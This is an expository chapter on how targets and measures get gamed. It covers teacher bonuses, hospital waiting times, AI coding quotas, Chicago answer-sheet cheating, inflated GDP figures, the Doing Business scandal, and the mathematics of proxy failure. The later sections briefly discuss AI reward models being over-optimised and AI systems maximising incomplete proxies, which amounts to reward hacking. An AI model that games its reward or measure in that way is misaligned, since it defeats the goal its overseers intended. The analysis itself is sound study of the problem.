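Glewwe and colleagues thought their results could differ from the early ones in India because of the countries, the tests or the programmes. The design of the prizes is a plausible explanation. In Kenya, each teacher's chance of a prize depended on the whole school, so one person's extra work had little effect on it, and the formula gave schools an easy way to raise their scores. India tried both group and individual bonuses. They did equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better in the second. Rewarding the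 whole school can therefore work, though it may make a programme less effective over time.

The length of a programme may also matter. Kenyan teachers knew that theirs was temporary, so they had little reason to invest in anything that would take years to show up in the scores. Differences in training may matter too, since a bonus can't get teachers to use methods they have never learned.

The Indian gains in other subjects may also come from how children learn. A pupil who reads better can make more sense of a science book, so effort spent on language raises science scores even if the science teacher does nothing new. That would reverse the prediction of the two-task example without changing the teacher's motives. The gains may instead reflect exam technique that carried over between subjects. Glewwe and colleagues note that some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, and that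 Indian teachers, like the Kenyan ones, held more preparation sessions without coming to school more often. However, technique alone seems unlikely to explain gains as large as those after five years.

These experiments don't show that any one country is typical, and evidence from rich countries is also mixed. Glewwe and colleagues cite a Kentucky programme in which scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. The evidence suggests that bonuses for test scores usually change what teachers do, and that the effect on learning depends heavily on the easiest way to earn the bonus, which for a few teachers is to alter the answers.

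### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for patients in England's National Health Service. It published ratings of hospitals, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Waiting time is easier to measure than most of what a hospital does for its patients, so the multitask model gives good reason to expect that the targets would draw effort away from other care.

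In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described various ways hospitals and ambulance services had gamed these targets. In one case, which matches the model almost exactly, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost vision over two years.

Carol Propper and co-authors looked for harm across the whole system by comparing England with Scotland, which hadn't adopted the same targets and sanctions. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. They found little sign that English hospitals had neglected care that the government monitored less closely, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

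The two findings are compatible, since an average over many hospitals can hide serious harm at one eye clinic. But the comparison with Scotland is better evidence about the policy as a whole, because individual cases of gaming can't show how common gaming was or what would have happened without the targets. Shorter waits were also a large part of what patients wanted from the health service, so the measured task, in terms of the two-task example, was valuable. Hospitals could therefore do somewhat worse on other work and still do more good overall. Health spending was also rising quickly, which probably let hospitals treat people sooner without taking as much from other patients. But spending was rising in Scotland too, so money alone can't easily explain the difference in waits.

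### A target for programmers

Software companies have recently started setting targets for how much their programmers produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers that he wanted to double productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

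The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the figure was 2.31 times its level in early 2025. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose only slightly when the target was announced, and increased mainly as each developer started using AI tools and then used them more. If developers had just been padding the count, it should have risen soon after the announcement, even among those without AI.

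AI's share of the increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowing for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests after adoption. Two other methods, designed for when people adopt at different times, gave smaller estimates, neither significant at the usual 5% level. These methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

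The neglected task in this case was reviewing other people's code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference.

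The amount of careful review increased, even though the share of pull requests that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 by the end, so the number with a written comment rose by roughly two thirds, from about 39 to 65. But the amount of code grew much faster, and the number of pull requests without a written comment quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

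It isn't clear that this did any harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely than usual to be followed by a bug fix. But these checks can miss code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. The target also didn't include cost. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

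The study also cannot show how much the target contributed to the queue of unreviewed code. He and colleagues describe no bonus for meeting the target, and AI would have made code easier to write in any case, so a company with the same tools and no target might well have had the same queue.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools together, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases (finished versions for others to use) rose by only 30%.

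They explain the gap by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Code and human work are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output $Y$ depends on code $A$ and human work $H$ as

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

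If both start at 1 and AI raises $A$ to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because human work would still limit output.

In the GitHub data, AI tools raised the number of pull requests to 2.5 times its previous level and the number of releases to 1.3 times. A gap like this can arise without any target, so it is not in itself evidence that anyone is gaming a measure. But it matters a lot which stage a company counts. A manager who asks for twice as many pull requests could get them and still be far from twice as much finished software.

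Releases are also only a proxy, since people write software for others to use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users need more time to find them.

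## How figures are gamed and falsified once they carry rewards

Teachers who drill their pupils for a test are still teaching them something, but people can also raise a figure without improving anything. They can change which cases it covers, how they classify or time events, or what they record. These forms of manipulation do different kinds of harm and leave different evidence.

### Three ways to meet a waiting-time target

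Suppose a hospital's emergency department gets 100 patients a day. Eighty have minor problems and leave within two hours, while the other 20 are seriously ill and need six hours. The government wants 90% of patients to leave within four hours, but only 80% do.

The hospital can choose easier cases. If it sends 12 of the seriously ill patients elsewhere, it meets the target for 80 of the remaining 88, or 91%. The figure is accurate, but it describes a healthier group than before. The 12 patients have a longer journey, and another hospital's figures get worse.

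It can also reclassify or retime events. If staff keep ten of the seriously ill patients in their ambulances for the first two hours, the clock starts late and their recorded stay is four hours, which brings the hospital to 90%. Bevan and Hood described the gaming of England's waiting-time targets and reported that ambulances queued outside some hospitals for this reason. People elsewhere who need an ambulance may then wait longer. The bills that British borrowers used to get round the corset were also a kind of reclassification, because the lending continued under a heading that £M3 didn't include.

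Staff can also report falsely, by recording four hours for ten patients who stayed six hours. This may do the least immediate harm, because no patient waits longer than before. But it distorts the figures most, and a ministry that believes them has no reason to send the extra doctors the department needs.

An inspector can check who is missing from a hospital's figures to catch it turning patients away. Measuring waiting times from the ambulance's arrival removes the reason to keep patients inside the ambulance. False entries are harder to find, and inspectors usually need a second record that the staff who made the entries don't control, such as the ambulance service's log.

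### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who scored badly on a multiple-choice exam and putting low-scoring schools on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt used the city's test data to look for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answers.

They looked for two signs together, one of which was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher with a few minutes alone with the answer sheets may fill in the same block of questions for many pupils. Suppose each of 20 pupils has an even chance of getting each of six hard questions right. On average, one pupil in 64 would get all six, so the class would probably contain none. If 12 pupils get all six, and many of them miss easier questions elsewhere, somebody may well have helped them.

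The teacher may simply have covered that topic unusually well, so Jacob and Levitt also looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. Pupils should keep most of what they have learned, but a falsified gain disappears once they move to an honest teacher.

On this evidence, serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's summary of the research, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat*, gives 3–5%. The estimate is a minimum because the method can miss other kinds of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

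The school system then let Jacob and Levitt test the method by giving more than 100 classrooms another exam in spring 2002 (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they suspected of cheating, but held up in classrooms with large gains and ordinary answer patterns. The method could therefore distinguish cheating from good teaching, which a search for large gains alone could not.

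Cheating in one classroom in 20 can't explain much of a city-wide rise in scores, but it could ruin a prize for the best classrooms. If 45 classrooms in 1,000 cheat and most of them show very large gains, a bonus for the top 50 could go mainly to classrooms that cheated. A false pass can also keep a child out of the summer school that Chicago provided for pupils who had fallen behind.

### Night lights and reported GDP

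Governments usually calculate their own GDP, and most want it to grow faster. Satellites provide a rough check, because a growing economy tends to give off more light at night. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, developed the method to improve growth estimates for countries with poor statistics. They also noticed that Myanmar's reported GDP had grown much faster than its lights, and suggested that its government might be willing to exaggerate growth.

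Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, a study whose final version appeared in 2022, tested this idea across the world. Let $Y_{it}$ be the reported GDP of country $i$ in year $t$, $L_{it}$ its average brightness and $A_{it}$ its score for political rights and civil liberties, from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free. The regression is

$$\ln Y_{it} = \mu_i + \delta_t + \phi_0 \ln L_{it} + \phi_1 A_{it} + \phi_2 A_{it}^2 + \phi_3\,(A_{it} \times \ln L_{it}) + \xi_{it}.$$

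The term $\mu_i$ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affects all of them in a given year, such as a new satellite. The terms in $A$ alone allow for autocracies having higher or lower GDP for the same amount of light. The key coefficient is $\phi_3$, which is positive if less free countries report more GDP growth for the same growth in light.

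An early version of Martinez's study, from 2018, covered 179 countries from 1992 to 2008. He estimated that a 10% rise in night-time light went with a rise in reported GDP of about 2.4% in the freest countries and about 3.1% in the least free. If light tracks true growth equally well in both, the least free countries exaggerate their growth by a factor of about 1.3. The final version covered 184 countries up to 2013 and put the exaggeration in autocracies at about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

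The main objection is that light may track output differently in different economies. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy both grow by 3% and report it honestly. The democracy builds suburbs and shops and becomes 12% brighter, while the autocracy builds dams and steelworks and becomes only 9% brighter. Reported GDP then rises by 0.25% for each 1% of extra light in the democracy and by 0.33% in the autocracy, as if the autocracy had exaggerated its growth by a third.

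The relationship between light and economic activity does vary from place to place. In the United States and Germany, light responds less to growth where output and population density are already high. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) reports that local light and local economic activity rise roughly in proportion in Italy and the United States, but not in Indonesia, and that errors are larger in dim areas. The older satellite data that Martinez used are also crude. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, show that economists often treat each reading as covering about one square kilometre, when the sensor's footprint is about 25 square kilometres. This blurring probably matters less for averages over whole countries.

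Such differences would affect Martinez's result only if they were correlated with political freedom. He found that sectors of the economy, urbanisation and access to electricity could not explain the result. When he allowed the relation between light and GDP to differ by country, so that the estimate depended only on changes in freedom within countries, the factor for the least free countries fell to 1.22 and was significant only at the 10% level.

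The timing of the gap is stronger evidence of manipulation. It was larger in years of low growth and before elections. Among countries that had qualified for the World Bank's grants and cheap loans, it appeared only after their income passed the eligibility limit, when looking poor no longer helped them get aid. The gap also appeared only in investment and government spending, not in private consumption, exports or imports, which outsiders can check more easily. This last pattern is less convincing, since an autocracy that really was building many dams might show it too.

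Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, examined how much the result depends on a few observations. Removing 110 carefully chosen observations out of 3,895 (2.8%) reverses the sign of $\phi_3$, but they proved that removing 28 or fewer cannot.

Democracies may exaggerate too. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, who also used night lights, found that a 1% overstatement of growth in democracies was followed by a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies do exaggerate, Martinez's 35% measures how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and the total exaggeration in autocracies is larger than 35%.

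### China's growth figures

In the late 1990s the Chinese Communist Party began to judge local officials partly on economic growth. Local statistical offices are formally part of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments pay for them and decide their staff's promotions. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the local figures with the national ones.

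In the mid-1990s the GDP figures of China's provinces added up to 4–6% less than the national total. By 2006 they added up to about 6% more, and the gap then settled at around 5%. After 2003 the whole excess came from industry. Some of it may be double counting rather than invented output, since Holz (2014) points out that several provinces may claim the output of one large firm that operates in all of them. Holz adds that the national statistics bureau knows about local exaggeration and largely avoids using local data.

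Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether the bureau corrected enough of the exaggeration. One check used value-added tax, which local officials collect but mostly have to pass to the central government, so inventing sales would cost them money. From about 2008, tax receipts from industry grew more slowly than reported industrial output. Replacing the official growth of industry, construction and trade with figures based on tax receipts lowered estimated annual GDP growth for 2010–2016, before adjusting for inflation, by about 1.8 percentage points.

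In a second check, Chen and colleagues estimated how each province's industrial output before 2008 was related to indicators such as electricity use, rail freight, trade, tax revenue and night lights. They then used later values of these indicators to predict output after 2008. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist David Dollar compared the two checks, using a version of the second that left out night lights and tax revenue.

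| Period | Overstatement of annual growth, tax check | Overstatement of annual growth, indicator check |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 3.3 points | −0.4 points |
| 2012–2016 | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 2010–2016 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

Dollar suspected that changes in tax exemptions had distorted the tax check around the financial crisis. China had restored exemptions for exporters, so exports could grow for several years without bringing in more tax. He concluded that the robust finding was an overstatement of about one point a year, which seems a better summary than the 1.8 in the paper's abstract.

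Researchers disagree about whether China's official figures overstate or understate its growth. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used night lights to argue in 2017 that growth might be higher than reported. There is less doubt that some local governments falsified data. In 2017 Liaoning province admitted that its cities and counties had done so for years. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) reports that comparing GDP with night lights detects known cases there and in the city of Zhenjiang.

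Dollar also noted that ten provinces, mostly in the northeast and the interior, accounted for much of the distortion in both checks, while large coastal provinces such as Guangdong had fairly good data. A national average is therefore a poor guide to any one governor.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored countries on the rules that small and medium-sized firms faced when, for instance, starting up, borrowing money or paying tax. According to the World Bank, the first edition covered 133 economies in 2003 and the last covered 190 in 2019. The report combined the scores into a single ranking, which politicians soon adopted as a target. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India aimed for the top 50 and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

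Much of this was real reform, since a country could rise in the ranking by making it quicker to register a company. But India's scores covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so officials could improve its rank without helping firms anywhere else. This resembles the hospital choosing easier cases, except that here the index's designers made the selection.

Governments could also pressure the people who compiled the scores. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the 2018 and 2020 editions after staff reported irregularities in June 2020. China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition, while the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Niepelt recounts in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* that staff tried adding Hong Kong's data to China's, and then changed China's indicators for starting a business, legal rights in borrowing and paying taxes. China came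 78th, so seven other countries each dropped a place.

WilmerHale said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved. Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time of the report, rejected its findings about her role. The investigation also covered data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021. Paul Romer, the Bank's former chief economist, says in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair showed he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. He had raised this concern in January 2018, shortly before he resigned.

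The replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. A country can therefore lead on one and lag on another, as happened in the first edition in 2024. Lawder reports in *World Bank launches new business climate survey* that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each came top in one category. B-READY also surveys firms about their experience, so a law that officials ignore should earn less credit than before.

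The firm surveys this design requires are slow and expensive, and the first edition covered only 50 economies. The second, published in December 2025, covered 101, and the World Bank planned a fuller edition for 2026, according to its *Business Ready 2025* (2025). Although the World Bank leaves out an overall ranking, others have still made one. *The New Times*, a Rwandan newspaper, headlined its report *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*.

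### The dismissal of the head of US labour statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each month how many jobs employers have added, and revises its first figures as more employers reply to its survey. In August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to Newsday (2026). President Trump then dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8 the year before.

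Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence (Mutikani, 2026). Statistical offices correct their errors by publishing revisions, so a revision of that size was a fair reason to ask about the survey's accuracy but not a sign of manipulation. The July estimate itself barely changed and later stood at 72,000.

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace McEntarfer. The White House withdrew the nomination because Antoni didn't have enough votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Pulls Antoni's Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025). Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. Matsumoto told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated or rigged the data, according to a Reuters story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. The Senate confirmed him by 51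 votes to 47 in August 2026, a year after Trump dismissed McEntarfer.

The appointment of a career economist who publicly disagreed with the accusation is reassuring, but pressure can make statistics less useful even if nobody alters them. Suppose people think a boom and a slump are equally likely. A report of a boom from a bureau they fully trust would make them certain of it. If they come to believe there is a 30% chance that the bureau will report a boom whatever happens, the same report leaves them only 77% sure. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026), Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the US labour department, says she expects whistleblowers to expose any actual meddling, but thinks lost trust and cuts to the bureau's resources could do more damage in the long run.

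### What the remedies cost

Audits work best when they are targeted. If an audit catches one cheat in 20, a teacher who cares only about money will still cheat for a bonus of £1,000 unless the penalty is worth more than £20,000. Retesting every class would catch more cheats but take up a lot of lesson time. With statistical screening like Jacob and Levitt's, auditors can concentrate on suspicious classrooms.

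But screening also flags honest teachers. Suppose teachers cheat in 45 of 1,000 classrooms, and a screen catches 80% of those classrooms while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It will flag 36 classrooms correctly and 19 wrongly, so about a third of the accusations would be false. A flag is therefore enough to justify retesting a class, but not dismissing its teacher. Audits also tend to come late. At the World Bank, staff gave the warning and formal reviews followed, so protecting people who report problems may be cheaper than adding inspections.

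Independent producers of statistics remove the most obvious conflict of interest. China has moved in this direction. Since 2012 large firms have sent their figures straight to a national database, though local governments still found ways to influence what firms entered. In 2019 the national bureau also took over the calculation of provincial GDP, which should reduce exaggeration by provinces but not pressure from the central government. Formal independence may not be enough. The World Bank did not belong to any one of the countries it scored, but it needed money from them, and McEntarfer's four-year term didn't protect her from dismissal.

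Second measures can be cheap, because the satellite images already exist. Such measures are better at revealing that a figure is wrong than at giving the correct one. In China, two reasonable checks gave answers that differed by a factor of three. Good second measures are hard to fake or have to agree with other people's records. Holz (2015) reports, for example, that when critics alleged that Chinese officials had falsified electricity data in 2012, an energy specialist doubted it. Five companies generated half of the country's power, and false figures from smaller producers would eventually have to match the accounts for fuel and money.

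A second measure used to check the first must also carry no rewards. The Chinese Communist Party's 1998 rules judged officials on growth in government revenue as well as output, and Liaoning's false figures included revenue. Night lights seem hard to fake partly because nobody has had much reason to try. If promotions began to depend on them, a governor could have the lights left on all night in empty offices.

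## When maximising an incomplete measure makes things worse: the mathematics

Picking whatever scores highest on a measure can mislead even when nobody is responding to a reward, as a governor does by leaving office lights on all night. Whether the result is merely disappointing or harmful depends mainly on how the measure's errors are distributed and whether what it leaves out competes with what it includes.

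### Picking the highest score

Suppose a charity can fund one of 1,000 projects and has a score for each. The score is the project's true value plus an independent error, and both follow the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 on average. As with the noisy school scores, half of that is luck, because value and error vary equally. The winning project's true value is therefore about 2.3 on average, which is still better than the average of 0 for a project picked at random.

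Searching more projects still helps. With a million projects, the top score would be about 6.9 and the project behind it would be worth about 3.4. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that, with $N$ options, the gain in the proxy grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and the genuine share of that gain stays fixed at the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. A fixed share of a growing gain also grows, so the rule does not support the paper's conclusion that stronger optimisation doesn't help.

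The score ranks projects less accurately among the highest scorers. Its correlation with value is 0.71 across all projects but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case "benign", because the goal keeps rising. They also allow the error to be correlated with the goal. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal $G$, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. For a high threshold $m$ on the proxy $M$,

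$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if everything is normally distributed, selecting for high proxy scores improves the goal on average whenever the two were positively correlated before selection.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare if errors follow a bell curve, but not all errors do. Suppose the charity's scores are exactly right, except that a clerk mistypes one in 1,000, making it too high by anything from a hundred to many millions. If any score is mistyped, the project with the largest mistake wins, and on average that project is an ordinary one.

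| Number of projects | Chance of at least one mistyped score | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.0 |

Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially as values grow. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a score are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected value of the goal back towards its average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 projects can then be little better than picking one at random. If the errors have light enough tails, as in a bell curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit as the selected score rises.

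Capping the score is a simple defence, but it can remove useful incentives. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, an AI system that trades shares has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses if its reward is capped.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. It largely assumes that the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. If the correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. This fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

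That rule would exclude most admissions tests, but it is too strict for many goals. In another of their examples, the goal is heavy-tailed too, and the trouble starts only when someone selects about one option in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme values of the goal, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection tightens. An investor looking for a company that will be worth thousands of times as much as a typical one may be in this position.

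### Errors that depend on the goal

Independent errors can erase the gain from selection but can't turn it into a loss. A better project is always at least as likely to clear a threshold as a worse one, so the projects that clear it are on average no worse than the whole pool. Selection can therefore do harm only if the errors depend on the goal.

This can happen without heavy tails or bias. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the goal follows the bell curve and the score is exactly right for every option more than one standard deviation from the average. The mediocre options in between get errors that average zero but have twice the goal's standard deviation. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, so the expected goal approaches its average as the score rises. The result would be worse if the worst options had the largest errors. For example, if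 the least healthy patients in a hospital had the most erratic test results, the healthiest-looking result might belong to one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in an extreme case of this kind the expected goal can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has shown before. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had an actual score of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. This shows that maximising a measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with actual satisfaction, but the model is too simple to show that real recommenders fail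 this badly.

In practice it is hard to tell which case applies, because the errors that matter are rare by definition. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score AI-written text and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They suspect that dependence between error and goal explains why such text has got worse in experiments that optimised it too hard.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A measure with no errors can still fail if it is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features that people value, each with a minimum level. Increasing any feature raises the value of the goal but uses more of a limited supply of resources. The proxy depends on only some of the features.

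Their first theorem is that if maximising the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, reducing it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Spending those resources on a measured feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

The proof assumes that cutting any feature frees resources, which isn't always true. In one version of the two-task teacher example, lively arithmetic lessons make it easier to encourage curiosity, and arithmetic becomes more tiring to teach if the teacher stops encouraging curiosity. Even a teacher who cared only about the arithmetic test would therefore provide half a unit of curiosity for each unit of arithmetic.

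Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical analysis of this model, works through a case with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The goal is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Suppose the world starts at $x = 3$ and $y = 3$, so the goal is 6, and that the process reduces beauty only when happiness cannot rise otherwise. Happiness can rise to about 3.58 without any loss of beauty, which takes the goal to 6.58, close to the best possible total of 6.64, where both features equal about 3.32. After this point, each gain in happiness is smaller than the loss of beauty it requires. At $x = 4$ and $y = 2$ the goal is back at 6, but the proxy can still rise. It reaches its maximum of about 4.25 when beauty hits zero. Gaining that last quarter of a unit of happiness removes two units of beauty,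 so the goal falls from 6 to about 4.25.

If the world starts at $x = 2$ and $y = 2$, the goal is only 4. Happiness can then rise to 4 before beauty has to fall, and the goal reaches 6. Further maximising leads to the same final state as before, with a goal of about 4.25. Maximising the same proxy under the same limit therefore does slight good from this starting point and considerable harm from the other. In both cases, stopping earlier would have been better.

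### When the goal ends up lower

Reducing an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always a mistake. Suppose the limit is $x + y \le 5$, the goal is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Maximising $y$ reduces $x$ to zero, but the goal then equals 10, its highest possible value. The theorem implies harm only under a further condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose *compactness*. This requires that, for every level of the goal, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit (ignoring the floors) and keep the goal at or above that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either break the resource limit or push the goal below the chosen level. They prove that compactness holds if and only if, for any level, a sufficiently low floor under an omitted feature guarantees that maximising the proxy will push the goal below that level. For instance, if the floor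 for beauty were −10, happiness could rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, yet the goal would fall to about −5.7.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it only determines what happens when the floors are low, and they may not be. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, but maximising the proxy improves it. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any goal with a lower limit. If the goal in the example were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, every state would pass a low enough level, so the set of states that pass would no longer be bounded. Maximising happiness would still sacrifice beauty in the same way.

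He suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where the goal is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends in *proxy failure*, meaning that raising the proxy eventually makes the goal worse. Both starting points in his example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

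Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem already says that the feature will end up at its floor. But it turns a technical question into one that people can argue about. Most academics would say that a university would be worse off if its papers had no originality at all, however many it published. They don't need a precise numerical goal to judge this, because Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. Minimal Balance requires even less, just a view of which states are best.

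All of these results describe the end of the process, but not how quickly it is reached. English hospitals that cut their waiting times never came close to reducing everything else to its lowest possible level, so the lack of widespread harm there doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Whether better measurement is worth its cost

Neth compares the cost of measuring the true goal with the *ideal proxy loss*, which is the highest achievable value of the goal minus the value that results from maximising the proxy. In his example, this loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Measuring and maximising the true goal is therefore better than maximising the proxy if it costs less than 2.4.

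He defines *actual proxy loss* as the goal's present value minus its value after maximising the proxy. The loss is about 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and about −0.25 starting from (2, 2), where maximising the proxy is better than leaving things alone.

The ideal loss can greatly overstate the value of better measurement, because few people have to choose between perfect knowledge and maximising a proxy as far as possible. Starting from (3, 3), doing nothing gives a goal of 6, and perfect measurement would add only 0.64. Someone who could stop raising happiness just before beauty began to fall would reach 6.58, and perfect measurement would then add only 0.06. An organisation that can notice when maximising a proxy starts to do harm, and stop, therefore needs a perfect measure much less than one that can't.

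### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a measure breaks its relation to the goal. The mathematics above covers two of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Mathematical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors | The best-scoring project is partly lucky | Goal plus independent error |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for | Happiness beyond 3.58 in Neth's example |
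| Causal | Acting on the measure changes its relation to the goal | Windmills alter the wind speeds that guided their placing | None |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones (the story may not be true) | None |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the regressional type with errors that follow the bell curve, which makes it look mild. The results on heavy tails show that the same mechanism can eliminate the entire gain. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into cases where people oversimplified the relationship and cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Neth's example belongs to the second group, because happiness and the goal rise together until resources run out and then move in opposite directions.

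Neither set of theorems includes people who respond to the measure, as happened with the corset on British banks and the altered answer sheets in Chicago. A proxy with light-tailed errors and no important omissions could still fail once someone's pay depended on it.

### Is proxy failure universal?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism underlies such failures in economics, neuroscience and ecology. They say that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, this creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They introduced the term "proxy failure" but use it more broadly than Neth does. They also acknowledge that the failure is often only partial.

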